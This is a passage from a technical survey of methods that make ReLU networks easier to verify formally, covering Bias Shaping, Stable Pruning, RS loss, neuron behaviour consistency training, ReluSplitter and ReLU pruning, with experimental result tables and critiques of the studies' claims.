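Xu and colleagues give the example of a neuron with bounds [−0.2, 2.2]. The lower bound is closer to zero, at a distance of 0.2. Adding 0.2 to the bias moves the bounds to [0, 2.4] and reduces the largest error of the linear relaxation from 0.18 to zero.

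The shift raises the neuron's output by exactly 0.2 on every input where the neuron was already on, and further training can cancel this constant increase by adjusting the biases of the next layer. The remaining error is at most 0.2 and occurs only on inputs where the neuron used to be off.

Bias Shaping also handles the neuron with bounds [−100, 0.1], on which RS loss fails. This neuron is only 0.1 away from being stable, so it is among the first that Bias Shaping adjusts.

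The method has weaknesses. It places the neuron exactly on the boundary, so the next weight update can make it unstable again. It also shifts all the selected neurons at once using bounds from before the shift, although a change in an early layer makes the bounds for later layers out of date. Making a neuron always active can even widen those later bounds. In the example, the neuron's output range grows from [0, 2.2] to [0, 2.4], which adds 0.2·|w| to the width of every interval it feeds with weight w.

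Like the RS penalty, the ranking depends on a neuron's scale, so Bias Shaping may pick neurons with small incoming weights regardless of how much they matter to the network.

A neuron also has only one bias for all images, so Bias Shaping uses one range per neuron for the whole mini-batch. But to make verification easier, a neuron only needs to be stable around each individual image. A neuron that is on for every image of a 3 and off for every image of a 7 may meet this condition, even though its range over the mini-batch includes both positive and negative values. If Bias Shaping makes this neuron always on or always off, the network loses a useful distinction and verification becomes only a little easier. This may partly explain why the method reduces accuracy in the results below.

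### Stable Pruning

Stable Pruning removes neurons instead of shifting them. It adapts DropNet, a pruning method that removes a few neurons at a time and trains the network between removals, because removing many at once damages accuracy. DropNet was designed to make networks smaller, and Xu and colleagues changed the rule for choosing which neurons to remove.

A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, so the method can remove it safely. It keeps neurons that are always on. It ranks the unstable neurons by their upper bound u and masks those with the smallest u by setting their weights and bias to zero. Further training of the remaining neurons then recovers some of the lost accuracy.

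Xu and colleagues introduce Stable Pruning with an example neuron whose bounds are [−0.2, 2.2], and they give its distance as 0.2, measured from zero to the nearer bound. But they describe the algorithm as ranking neurons by upper bound, which is 2.2 here. Ranking by upper bound makes more sense. Masking replaces a neuron's output with zero, so the upper bound is the largest change that masking can cause. A neuron with the mirrored bounds [−2.2, 0.2] has the same distance to its nearer bound, but masking it changes its output by at most 0.2, compared with 2.2 for the example neuron.

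| Bounds | Distance in Bias Shaping | Bounds after Bias Shaping | Distance in Stable Pruning | Largest change in output from masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.2, 2.2] | 0.2 | [0, 2.4], always on | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| [−2.2, 0.2] | 0.2 | [−2.4, 0], always off | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Bias Shaping treats the two neurons as equally close to stability. Stable Pruning should remove the lower one early and the upper one late or never.

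A masked neuron outputs zero on every input, so it is stable for every image and every radius, whereas Bias Shaping makes a neuron stable only over the estimated range. Masking also narrows the bounds in the next layer, because it removes one term from each sum. However, Stable Pruning can only turn neurons off, so it doesn't help with neurons that are nearly always on.

### The experiment

Xu and colleagues used three architectures from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP. M2 and M6 are fully connected MNIST networks with two and six hidden layers of 256 neurons each. C3 is a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 250 neurons. They trained each network for 20 epochs with five random seeds and reported the averages. The baseline used ordinary training with none of the 18 combinations.

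The verifiers were α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum, the three best available tools from that year's competition. All three split unstable neurons. Each verifier received 50 local robustness properties per network, made from ten images and five radii chosen so that roughly half the properties would hold. It had 300 seconds, 8 GB of memory and one processor core for each property, an odd setup for α,β-CROWN, which was designed for GPUs.

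Xu's radii are small, at 0.012 to 0.020 on MNIST and 0.0018 to 0.0026 on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues used 0.1 to 0.3 on MNIST. The speedups in the two studies are not comparable, both because the radii differ and because Xiao's control networks already had adversarial training and sparsity, which both make verification easier. Xu's baseline is an ordinary network with more room for improvement.

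To count stable neurons, Xu and colleagues modified a fourth verifier, NeuralSAT, because existing verifiers did not record the number.

### Results by architecture

| Network | Hidden neurons | Best combination without loss of test accuracy | Increase in share of stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 512 | RS loss with NIP | more than 26 percentage points |
| M6 | 1,536 | RS loss with SIP | 55 percentage points |
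| C3 | more than 11,000 | Stable Pruning | about 1 percentage point |

On M2, 26 percentage points are about 133 neurons, and on M6, 55 points are about 845. The convolutional network had little room for improvement because a very high share of its neurons was already stable. The tiny radius probably explains much of this, since few neurons switch when the input hardly changes. One percentage point is still more than a hundred neurons in a network of this size.

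RS loss, the older method, produced both of the large gains on the fully connected networks, even though Xu and colleagues searched for good settings for Bias Shaping and Stable Pruning but reused a published setting for RS loss. Bias Shaping did better only when they accepted a loss of accuracy. On M2, it raised the share of stable neurons by another 7 percentage points but lowered test accuracy by just over one point. As with the strongest RS setting in the previous section, that loss is large relative to an MNIST classifier's error rate.

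More stable neurons generally meant more solved problems. RS loss increased the number of solved problems by a factor of up to 5.92 without reducing accuracy. Each network had only 50 properties, so the baseline in that comparison can have solved no more than about eight on average. On M2, Bias Shaping reduced accuracy by one point and let α,β-CROWN solve 1.67 times as many problems.

"Solved" here means that the verifier either proved the property or found a counterexample, so a network can score well by being easy to break. Stable training may also have changed a network's robustness, in which case the radii, which were difficult for the baseline, could be easy for that network for reasons unrelated to stability.

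MN-BaB already solved all 50 problems on the baseline versions of M2 and M6, so only its runtime could improve. On M2, RS loss with NIP made it 14 times faster without a loss of accuracy. Speedups exceeded 30-fold when accuracy fell by about one point. The 14-fold figure is the cleanest speedup in the study, because runtimes leave out unsolved problems and here the baseline had none. Elsewhere, a stabilised network may let the verifier finish harder problems, which adds their long runtimes to the average and can hide part of the speedup. With that caveat, nnenum was up to five times faster on M6, and α,β-CROWN had smaller gains on C3, which MN-BaB does not support.

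Each of these results comes from the best of up to 18 combinations, picked after the experiment. Xu and colleagues found that the best combination varied with the verifier and the problem, so someone who has to choose one before training should expect worse results.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first and nnenum eleventh. MN-BaB, which had the largest speedup, was no longer among the competitors, and the gains for α,β-CROWN were smaller.

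### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

A comparison of two trained networks cannot isolate the effect of stability, because training also changes the weights, the margins and the answers to the verification problems. Li and Nguyen's tool ReluSplitter, presented in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), instead makes stable neurons in a trained network unstable without changing the function the network computes.

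Suppose a neuron has pre-activation z between 3 and 7, so it is always on. ReluSplitter picks a number τ inside this range, say 4.5, and replaces the neuron with two others, ReLU(z − τ) and ReLU(τ − z). Their bounds are [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1.5], so both are unstable. A neuron in an extra layer then computes

ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ = z,

and the original value is back. The linear relaxation, which was exact for the original neuron, can now be off by as much as 0.94 in either direction.

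The replacement also makes the network bigger, which could slow verification on its own. Li and Nguyen therefore built a second version of each network with the same extra neurons but no added instability, and subtracted its slowdown. In the table, a value of 1 means that instability added as much time as the original problem took.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
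| MNIST, fully connected (41 problems) | α,β-CROWN | 11.54 | 0.02 | 148.69 |
| | NeuralSAT | 5.28 | 0.25 | 65.04 |
| | nnenum | 5.91 | 3.01 | 52.93 |
| | Marabou | 5.82 | 0.73 | 19.26 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (86 problems) | α,β-CROWN | 1.86 | 0.79 | 24.87 |
| | NeuralSAT | 8.72 | 1.49 | 44.45 |

The MNIST networks belong to the same family as M2 and M6, and Marabou is a successor to Reluplex. The experiment is good evidence that unstable neurons by themselves slow verification. But the medians are far below the means. For α,β-CROWN on MNIST, instability added 2% or less to the runtime of about half the problems, and a few hard problems account for most of the average increase. Li and Nguyen explain that fixed overhead, such as loading libraries, takes up most of the runtime on easy problems. They also started only from problems that the verifiers could solve quickly. Some of the modified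 problems became very hard. Of 55 that had timed out on convolutional and residual networks, the verifiers could solve only 7 with a 20-minute limit.

However, the added neurons differ from those in an ordinary network because the two in each pair are never on together. A pair therefore has only two possible states, although a verifier that handles the neurons separately may consider four. The slowdowns show that instability can slow verification, but we cannot infer from them how much time a training method would save by removing the same number of ordinary unstable neurons.

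### Finding stable neurons during the search

A verifier can also find stable neurons without any change to training. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) built this into VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT, in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. After each split, VeriStable looks for other neurons that have become stable as a result and does not split them later. Three of the four researchers also worked on the training study.

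In the VeriStable paper's small worked example, the initial bounds on one neuron are [−0.16, 0.9], so the neuron is unstable. Linear programming then tightens the bounds to [0, 0.9], which makes the neuron stable and leaves the verifier one fewer to split. VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, but it also searches branches in parallel and restarts when it makes poor progress, so the gain can't be attributed to stability alone.

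Duong and colleagues object that methods such as RS loss do not verify the original network. Retraining produces a different network, which is a serious drawback for someone who has to verify one already in use. It matters less to someone who has yet to train the network and can deploy the stable version.

Stable training and stabilisation during the search can work together. Xu's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Enhancing Neural Network Verification Performance*, treats them as two remedies for the same bottleneck. Their gains may not multiply, though, because training a neuron to be stable saves little if the verifier would have found it to be stable early in the search.

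### Why tighter bounds did not reliably help

In the study by Xu and colleagues, the best results came from SDD, NIP and SIP, and which of the three did best varied with the verifier and the problem. ALR and ALRo, the two tightest estimators, had no consistent advantage, even though tighter estimators penalise fewer stable neurons by mistake.

Depth may partly explain why NIP was best on M2 and SIP on M6. Interval arithmetic is already exact in the first hidden layer, so a tighter method cannot improve the bounds there. That layer holds half of M2's neurons but only a sixth of M6's. Depth does not explain why ALR and ALRo failed to beat SIP on M6.

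The weight of the penalty is another possible cause. Xu and colleagues gave RS loss a weight of 0.0001 with every estimator, but tighter bounds change both the value of the penalty and its gradient, so a weight that suits one estimator may be too strong or too weak for another. They acknowledge that fixed settings may have understated the possible benefit.

Loose bounds may also help directly. If training pushes a neuron until even interval arithmetic shows it to be stable, its true range usually lies some distance from zero, and this margin makes the neuron more likely to stay stable around a test image. With tight bounds, a neuron can count as stable when its true range barely excludes zero. Training doesn't need an exact count of stable neurons, because the verifier later computes its own tighter bounds.

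Earlier work on certified training had shown that tighter bounds do not guarantee better training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports that training with interval bounds significantly outperformed methods based on linear relaxations on many tasks, although these looser bounds could make training unstable, especially at the start. Linear relaxations could also slow training by a factor of hundreds.

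The increase in training time was smaller in the study by Xu and colleagues, but still large. On M2, RS loss with ALRo took more than five times as long to train as the baseline. ALRo improves the α values by repeated gradient steps, so each estimate involves a small optimisation problem, and RS loss needs a new estimate for every mini-batch. Bias Shaping and Stable Pruning need one only every 5 to 50 mini-batches, so the estimates add less training time. On C3, RS loss was impractical with either ALR or ALRo. Most other combinations added negligible training time.

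SDD's success is the most surprising of these results, because SDD computes no bounds and ignores the perturbation radius. With RS loss, it was still among the best estimators for networks that had to keep their accuracy. Evidently, a rough estimate of which side of zero a neuron is on can be enough to guide training, even when it gives no guarantee for any region.

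## Training for consistent activations without computing bounds

Liu and colleagues' neuron behaviour consistency (NBC) training also avoids computing bounds, but unlike SDD, it searches the region around each image. During training, an attack looks for an allowed input x′ whose hidden activations differ as much as possible from those of the original image x. Training then adjusts the weights to make the two sets of activations more alike.

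### The loss

A neuron is consistent between x and x′ if its pre-activation has the same sign at both. Ideally, training would maximise the number of consistent neurons at the worst x′, but this count has a zero gradient almost everywhere, like the sign test behind RS loss. Liu and colleagues replace it with a smooth score:

C(x, x′) = Σᵢ cos(zᵢ(x), zᵢ(x′)) / 2^rᵢ − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

Training minimises

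cross-entropy(f(x), t) − β · (minimum of C(x, x′) over allowed x′).

The cross-entropy is the usual classification loss on the original image. The vector zᵢ holds the pre-activations of hidden layer i, and the cosine is 1 when the vectors at x and x′ point in the same direction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted class probabilities match at x and x′ and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β was 1 on MNIST and between 2 and 5 on CIFAR-10.

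Here rᵢ is the layer's rank by size, starting from the smallest. In a network with hidden layers of 3,136, 1,568 and 100 neurons, the layer weights are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The smaller weights are meant to leave the large middle layers free to extract complex features. On a small CIFAR-10 network, giving all layers a weight of 1 raised the stable share from 62% to 67% but lowered test accuracy from 69.5% to 68.1%.

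Each training step has three parts:

1. Pick a random x′ in the region. The attack cannot start at x itself, because the score is at its maximum there and its gradient is zero.
2. Take ten gradient steps that lower C, moving x′ back into the region whenever it leaves.
3. Compute the loss at the final x′ and update the weights.

This takes roughly as much computation as adversarial training with the same number of steps. Without the cosine terms, the loss would have the same form as the loss in TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training whose only penalty is the KL term. Comparing the method with TRADES therefore approximately isolates the effect of the cosine terms, although the coefficients may differ.

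### What the cosine rewards

The cosine is a loose stand-in for the number of sign changes:

| Pre-activations at x | Pre-activations at x′ | Neurons that switch | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | (10, −0.1) | 1 of 2 | 0.9998 |
| (10, 1) | (1, 10) | 0 of 2 | 0.198 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 2 of 2 | −1 |

The loss depends more on large activations than on signs. In the first row, half the neurons switch and the penalty hardly changes, while in the second, no neuron switches and the penalty is large. The third row shows that the cosine ranges from −1 to 1, not from 0 to 1 as Liu and colleagues state. Their range would be right for activations after the ReLU, which are never negative, but the algorithm uses pre-activations. This error probably does no harm, since training increases the cosine either way.

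A high cosine limits switching to some extent. If both vectors are scaled to length 1, their squared distance is 2(1 − cos), and each neuron that switches adds at least the square of its scaled value to that distance. At a cosine of 0.9998, the neurons that switch can therefore account for at most 0.04% of the layer's squared length. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with equally large pre-activations, none could switch. Hundreds of neurons with small pre-activations could still switch in a layer where a few large ones make up nearly all of the squared length.

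An unstable neuron with small bounds adds less error to the relaxation (at most 0.05 for bounds of ±0.1, before the outgoing weights multiply it), but it still needs its own 0/1 variable. The cosine also fixes only part of RS loss's scale problem. It doesn't change when a whole layer shrinks, but if the incoming weights of one unstable neuron shrink, that neuron's switching has almost no effect on the loss.

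### What an attack misses

Interval bounds can make stable neurons appear unstable. Like the sampled estimators, an attack can instead miss unstable neurons, because its gradient steps may stop far from the worst input.

Even a perfect attack would miss some unstable neurons, because it returns one x′ for the whole network. For example, suppose two neurons have pre-activations 0.9 − t and 0.9 + t, where t ranges over [−1, 1] and is 0 at the original image. The first switches off only when t is above 0.9, and the second only when t is below −0.9, so both are unstable but no single input switches off both. Starting the attack from random points helps, since different training steps can find different unstable neurons.

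The results below do not depend on the attack's own estimate, because the verifier computes its own bounds to count stable neurons.

### Results on MNIST

Liu and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which has greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The small and medium MNIST networks have about 170,000 parameters each, and the large one has 1.9 million. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN with a limit of 120 seconds per image (180 on CIFAR-10). They tested 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 200 from CIFAR-10, and reported results for a single random seed.

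All the MNIST networks were trained at ε = 0.3. Each table entry gives verified accuracy in percent, with the mean percentage of stable neurons in brackets. The mean times exclude images with a counterexample, since an attack often finds the counterexample quickly.

| Network, ε | NBC | RS loss | TRADES | Adversarial training | Time, NBC (s) | Time, RS (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.1 | 97.2 (84.7) | 96.4 (68.0) | 96.6 (72.0) | 95.0 (84.7) | 2.9 | 3.9 |
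| Small, 0.2 | 92.2 (64.5) | 79.0 (25.2) | 89.5 (34.8) | 86.7 (65.7) | 7.3 | 29.7 |
| Small, 0.3 | 60.1 (47.8) | 7.0 (2.4) | 29.4 (6.2) | 35.5 (40.7) | 55.0 | 113.8 |
| Medium, 0.1 | 97.0 (86.6) | 96.9 (65.9) | 96.8 (69.4) | 93.0 (81.5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Medium, 0.2 | 91.8 (68.0) | 71.8 (20.5) | 85.6 (27.7) | 71.3 (66.1) | 8.8 | 41.2 |
| Medium, 0.3 | 47.4 (53.9) | 3.9 (1.4) | 13.3 (2.9) | 8.2 (37.2) | 72.9 | 116.6 |
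| Large, 0.1 | 96.6 (92.1) | 86.0 (48.4) | 94.5 (78.4) | 87.8 (69.3) | 3.9 | 20.7 |
| Large, 0.2 | 46.3 (68.7) | 1.5 (4.3) | 2.3 (17.2) | 0.2 (10.0) | 71.9 | 118.3 |
| Large, 0.3 | 0.0 (52.5) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) | 120.0 | 120.0 |

Test accuracy was between 98.2% and 99.3% for every network, and NBC was never more than 0.3 points below RS loss. The advantage over TRADES suggests that the cosine terms help, but there is little to gain on the smaller networks at ε = 0.1.

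The last row shows that a large network can be too hard to verify even when most of its neurons are stable. NBC made more than half the neurons stable, but the verifier still proved nothing. The network has about 48,000 hidden neurons, so some 23,000 were still unstable. Stabilising the other 25,000 shrinks the worst-case search enormously, but the search is still far too large for any computer.

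The RS baseline is much weaker than the original. At ε = 0.3, Xiao and colleagues verified 80.68% of images on a network almost identical to the medium one, with an older verifier and the same time limit. Their network had about 102 unstable neurons, while Liu and colleagues' medium RS network had about 4,700 and their NBC network about 2,200. Even Xiao and colleagues' control network reached 77.99%.

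Part of the difference comes from a choice about accuracy, since Xiao's RS network had a test accuracy of 97.33% and the two newer networks about 99%. The main reason is probably that Xiao's training also included sparsity steps and removed rarely used ReLUs, which Liu and colleagues do not list in their training details. The comparison is evidence that NBC beats RS loss alone, but not that it beats the full 2018 training procedure.

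### The 450% speedup

Liu and colleagues claim a speedup of up to 450% but do not state the baseline. The medium MNIST network at ε = 0.2 fits this figure. Its mean verification time over all images, including those with counterexamples, was 39.1 seconds with RS loss and 8.7 seconds with NBC, which is 4.5 times as fast. The small Fashion-MNIST network at the same radius fits equally well, with 42.7 seconds for adversarial training and 9.5 seconds for NBC.

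The ratio was larger than either of these on the large MNIST network at ε = 0.1, where the mean time fell from 20.6 seconds with RS loss to 4.0, a factor of about 5. As in the earlier RS loss experiments, timeouts may hide part of the speedup.

### Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10

The results are more mixed on the harder datasets. The training radius was 0.3 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network, ε | NBC | RS loss | TRADES | Adversarial training | Time, NBC (s) | Time, RS (s) |
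|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion small, 0.1 | 69.1 (78.9) | 70.1 (68.0) | 53.5 (36.6) | 30.6 (66.7) | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Fashion small, 0.3 | 35.6 (54.2) | 31.2 (14.4) | 5.3 (6.2) | 0.4 (15.2) | 27.0 | 50.7 |
| Fashion medium, 0.1 | 65.5 (86.2) | 70.0 (65.2) | 49.3 (31.1) | 2.0 (47.7) | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Fashion medium, 0.3 | 17.4 (57.4) | 30.0 (12.6) | 0.2 (1.9) | 0.0 (5.8) | 79.8 | 56.8 |
| Fashion large, 0.1 | 63.3 (84.4) | 27.1 (6.7) | 16.3 (4.4) | 0.2 (3.8) | 22.1 | 82.7 |
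| Fashion large, 0.3 | 17.4 (43.8) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 85.4 | 120.0 |
| CIFAR small, 2/255 | 42.0 (91.6) | 48.5 (80.4) | 46.5 (79.3) | 49.0 (76.2) | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR small, 8/255 | 7.5 (57.7) | 1.0 (10.8) | 1.0 (10.1) | 0.5 (5.8) | 124.3 | 174.3 |
| CIFAR medium, 2/255 | 44.0 (94.2) | 47.5 (74.8) | 50.0 (77.6) | 51.0 (69.6) | 15.8 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR medium, 8/255 | 2.5 (65.3) | 0.5 (2.5) | 0.5 (4.2) | 0.5 (1.2) | 163.4 | 176.6 |
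| CIFAR large, 2/255 | 39.0 (80.3) | 12.0 (44.1) | 24.0 (53.4) | 9.0 (42.3) | 68.3 | 150.9 |
| CIFAR large, 8/255 | 0.5 (43.3) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.1) | 177.8 | 180.0 |

On the medium Fashion-MNIST network at ε = 0.3, training with NBC produced more than four times the share of stable neurons that RS loss did, but the network trained with RS loss had much higher verified accuracy and took less time to verify. The two networks had almost the same accuracy under a gradient attack (59.5% and 58.9%), so a difference in robustness probably doesn't explain the gap. The remaining unstable neurons may have had wider bounds in the NBC network, but the share of stable neurons doesn't measure bound width.

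NBC was also less accurate on CIFAR-10, with test accuracy 4 to 9 points below RS loss, 5 to 7 below TRADES and 11 to 15 below adversarial training. On the small and medium networks at 2/255, NBC had the most stable neurons and the shortest times, but it verified the fewest images because it classified fewer of them correctly.

### Accuracy-matched comparison

Liu and colleagues trained ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and then fine-tuned them with each method to similar test accuracies, so that differences in ease of verification would not come from lost accuracy. They trained and verified with a perturbation radius of 2/255.

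| Network | Method | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Stable neurons | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | NBC | 69.0% | 46.0% | 77.6% | 37.8 |
| | RS loss | 69.3% | 44.5% | 60.9% | 44.4 |
| | TRADES | 69.8% | 38.5% | 53.0% | 67.3 |
| | Adversarial training | 69.6% | 39.5% | 50.8% | 63.8 |
| Medium | NBC | 74.0% | 45.5% | 56.8% | 55.0 |
| | RS loss | 74.4% | 41.5% | 49.4% | 77.1 |
| | TRADES | 74.7% | 35.0% | 46.9% | 85.3 |
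| | Adversarial training | 74.4% | 28.5% | 39.4% | 103.1 |
| Large | NBC | 77.0% | 25.6% | 80.1% | 126.2 |
| | RS loss | 78.0% | 2.5% | 21.9% | 176.8 |
| | TRADES | 77.6% | 5.5% | 27.7% | 165.9 |
| | Adversarial training | 77.8% | 1.0% | 17.0% | 177.2 |

This is the fairest test of NBC, which comes first on all three networks. On the small network, though, NBC verified 92 images and RS loss verified 89, a difference too small to rank them with a sample of 200. NBC's lead on the large network is convincing, even allowing for its slightly lower test accuracy. All the verified accuracies are well below the 58.30% that Han and Kim measured for certified training at this radius, on a different network.

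Liu and colleagues also compared NBC and RS loss at accuracies closer to that of the ordinary network. On the small network, both methods gave 75.0% test accuracy, but 33.0% of images were verified with NBC and only 1.5% with RS loss. Much of this gap is due to NBC's greater robustness, since accuracy under attack was 56.1% with NBC and 26.4% with RS loss.

They also tested one certified training method, SABR. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, all 50 tasks were verified for the NBC network and 22% for the SABR network. The SABR run was probably badly tuned, because its network had a test accuracy of just 89.25%, while Xiao and colleagues had already listed a certified network from 2018 with 99.00% at this radius.

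### Other radii

Liu and colleagues criticise RS loss for depending on one radius and claim that NBC networks stay easy to verify at different radii, but they never tested a radius larger than the training radius. A smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one, so a neuron that is stable at ε = 0.3 is also stable at 0.1. Any method that stabilises neurons at the training radius therefore stabilises them at smaller radii too.

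The medium MNIST network with RS loss had its lowest verified accuracy, 3.9%, at the radius used in training and almost matched NBC at radius 0.1, so a change of radius does not explain the weak RS results either. NBC's verified accuracy also falls steeply as the radius grows. On the small CIFAR-10 network it was 42.0% at 2/255, 31.0% at 4/255, 17.0% at 6/255 and 7.5% at 8/255. The results support the narrower claim that, up to the training radius, verified accuracy usually falls more slowly with NBC than with the other three methods. It is unknown whether NBC networks stay easy to verify beyond that radius.

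### Combining methods

The best result on the large MNIST network came from training with RS loss first and then adding NBC. At ε = 0.2, this raised verified accuracy from 1.5% to 88.5%, compared with 46.3% for NBC alone, and lowered test accuracy by only half a percentage point. At ε = 0.3, verified accuracy was 38.9% with the combination and zero with either method alone.

On MNIST, combining NBC with TRADES was no better than using NBC alone. On the small network, the verified accuracies and shares of stable neurons are identical at all three radii. This makes sense because the NBC loss already contains the TRADES penalty.

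Combining methods reduced accuracy more in other experiments. On the large CIFAR-10 network, adding NBC to RS loss raised verified accuracy at ε = 2/255 from 12.0% to 44.5% but lowered test accuracy by 13.4 points. On the small Fashion-MNIST network, the same combination lowered both test accuracy and verified accuracy at every radius. On the medium MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the combination reached 79.0% verified accuracy and 96.4% test accuracy, both slightly below the results for the original RS network of Xiao and colleagues.

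## Replacing or removing individual ReLUs

RS loss and NBC training leave every ReLU in the network and adjust the weights to stop it switching. Other methods remove ReLUs, either by deleting the neuron, as Stable Pruning does, or by replacing the ReLU with a linear function. Some of these changes leave the network's function exactly the same, but the others alter it and can reduce accuracy.

### Exact removal

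A neuron that is stable over the whole input domain can be removed without changing the network's output. For MNIST, that domain contains every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, so it is far larger than the box around one test image. An always-off neuron outputs zero, so it can be deleted. An always-on neuron is linear, so it can be merged into the next layer by the substitution described earlier for tighter interval bounds.

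Merging can add weights, though. A neuron with 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights has 200 in total, but removing it may require 10,000 direct connections between the layers on either side. Other always-on neurons in the same layer can share those connections, so merging saves weights only if it removes more than 50 of these neurons.

The hard part is finding the stable neurons. Earlier methods solved two MILPs per neuron, exactly or approximately, for its largest and smallest pre-activation. Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, solve a single MILP for the whole network. They use the fact that instability is much easier to prove than stability: one input that turns the neuron on and one that turns it off are enough. Their method has four steps:

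1. Run the training set through the network. Put the neurons that never turned on in a list P and the neurons that never turned off in a list Q. All other neurons are unstable.
2. Search for an input that puts as many listed neurons as possible into the state they have not yet shown, by maximising Σ aᵢ over P plus Σ (1 − aᵢ) over Q. Here aᵢ is the 0/1 variable for neuron i in the usual encoding.
3. Whenever the solver finds an input with a positive score, strike the neurons it switched off the lists and continue.
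4. Stop when the solver proves that the maximum is zero. No input can switch the remaining neurons, so all of them are stable.

The solver does not have to restart after each discovery, because it can drop neurons from the objective while it runs. Any valid image corresponds to a solution of the MILP, so the method also gets candidate inputs with little computation by taking the input from each linear relaxation and running the network on it.

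The median speedup over the previous method was 83× on MNIST, 183× on CIFAR-10 and 137× on CIFAR-100. The preprint of *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* gave a median of only 21×. These speedups are for finding the stable neurons, not for verifying the network afterwards.

How many neurons the method can remove depends on training. Without an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, it could remove almost nothing. With a penalty small enough to leave MNIST accuracy unchanged, it removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large networks. A moderate penalty raised test accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations of architecture and dataset, and 14 of those 17 networks were also compressible. The penalty probably helps because smaller weights narrow a neuron's interval, so the bias can more easily keep the neuron on one side of zero.

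Exact removal probably helps a complete verifier only modestly. A neuron that is stable over the whole domain is also stable around every test image, and a verifier with good bounds will usually detect this on its own. Removing the neuron beforehand should therefore save some build time but hardly shrink the search tree. Exact removal is also limited to small networks. Serra and colleagues increased the size of their MNIST networks until most runs exceeded three hours, and the largest they studied had two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100.

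### Removal checked by a verifier

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, also remove some neurons that switch between active and inactive. They build a second copy of the network with one ReLU replaced by a linear function, and use the verifier Marabou to search for an input that the two networks classify differently. If none exists, the replacement doesn't change the classification, so any later proof that the smaller network's class stays constant in a region also holds for the original.

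The logits may still change. In one of their examples, the replacement reduces the margin at one input from 1.0 to 0.4 without changing the predicted class. A smaller margin can make later robustness queries harder, so a network with fewer ReLUs isn't necessarily faster to verify.

They tested the approach on the 45 collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex study, each with 300 ReLUs. Only 4.2% of the neurons were stable over the whole input domain. The networks have only five inputs, so Lahav and Katz divided each input's range into eight parts and simplified a separate copy of the network for each of the 32,768 resulting pieces. In a sample of 50 pieces, they could remove an average of 82.5% of the neurons. On average, 70.2% of all neurons were removable because they were stable, and another 12.3% because they switched without affecting the class.

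The verifier could spend up to four hours on each query, so this only makes sense if many later queries reuse the simplified networks. It also doesn't scale to images, because halving the range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

Lahav and Katz also consider replacements that introduce a bounded error. For a neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, the best linear replacement is

h = u(z − l/2)/(u − l),

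with a largest error of −l·u/(2(u − l)). This is half the largest error of the linear relaxation, or 0.09 for the earlier neuron with bounds [−0.2, 1.8]. But later layers can amplify these errors. When they allowed an error of 0.01 per neuron, the share of removed neurons rose only from 4.2% to 4.9%, while the guaranteed bound on the output error rose to 525. They consider that bound far from tight, but a guarantee that weak is of little use.

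### ReLU pruning

Removing ReLUs takes much less computation without the guarantee. Xiao and colleagues count how often each neuron is on across the training images. They replace a neuron with zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of the images, and with the identity function, which outputs the pre-activation unchanged, if it is off for fewer than 10%. Both replacements make the neuron linear for every image and every radius.

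The figures below are for their small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, which already had adversarial training, an ℓ1 penalty and weight pruning.

| | Before ReLU pruning | After ReLU pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable neurons (mean) | 502.7 | 278.2 |
| Solve time (mean, s) | 11.71 | 6.43 |
| Build time (mean, s) | 19.30 | 9.61 |
| Test accuracy | 98.99% | 98.94% |
| Verified accuracy | 89.13% | 91.58% |

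Total time fell by almost half, while the pruned network made five more errors on 10,000 test images. About two thirds of the reduction in solve time came from fewer timeouts, whose share fell from 5.80% to 2.87%. This is a very good result for a method that needs no bounds or extra loss term. The earlier comparison used the pruned network as its control, so the 13-fold reduction in solve time from RS loss is in addition to the reduction from pruning.

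The rule ignores the size of a neuron's output and the neuron's function. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, a neuron that responds to most images of one class and to nothing else would be active on less than 10% of the images and fall below the threshold. The tiny loss of accuracy suggests that removing such neurons did little harm on MNIST, where the network had more neurons than it needed. It could do more harm on harder datasets.

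### Linearity grafting

*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes account of a neuron's importance and learns the linear function that replaces its ReLU. The method starts from an adversarially trained network and gives each neuron two scores between 0 and 1. The instability score r_u ranks the neuron by the number of images for which the verifier's bounds straddle zero. The significance score r_s ranks it by the size of the gradient at its activation, which estimates how much the neuron matters to the network.

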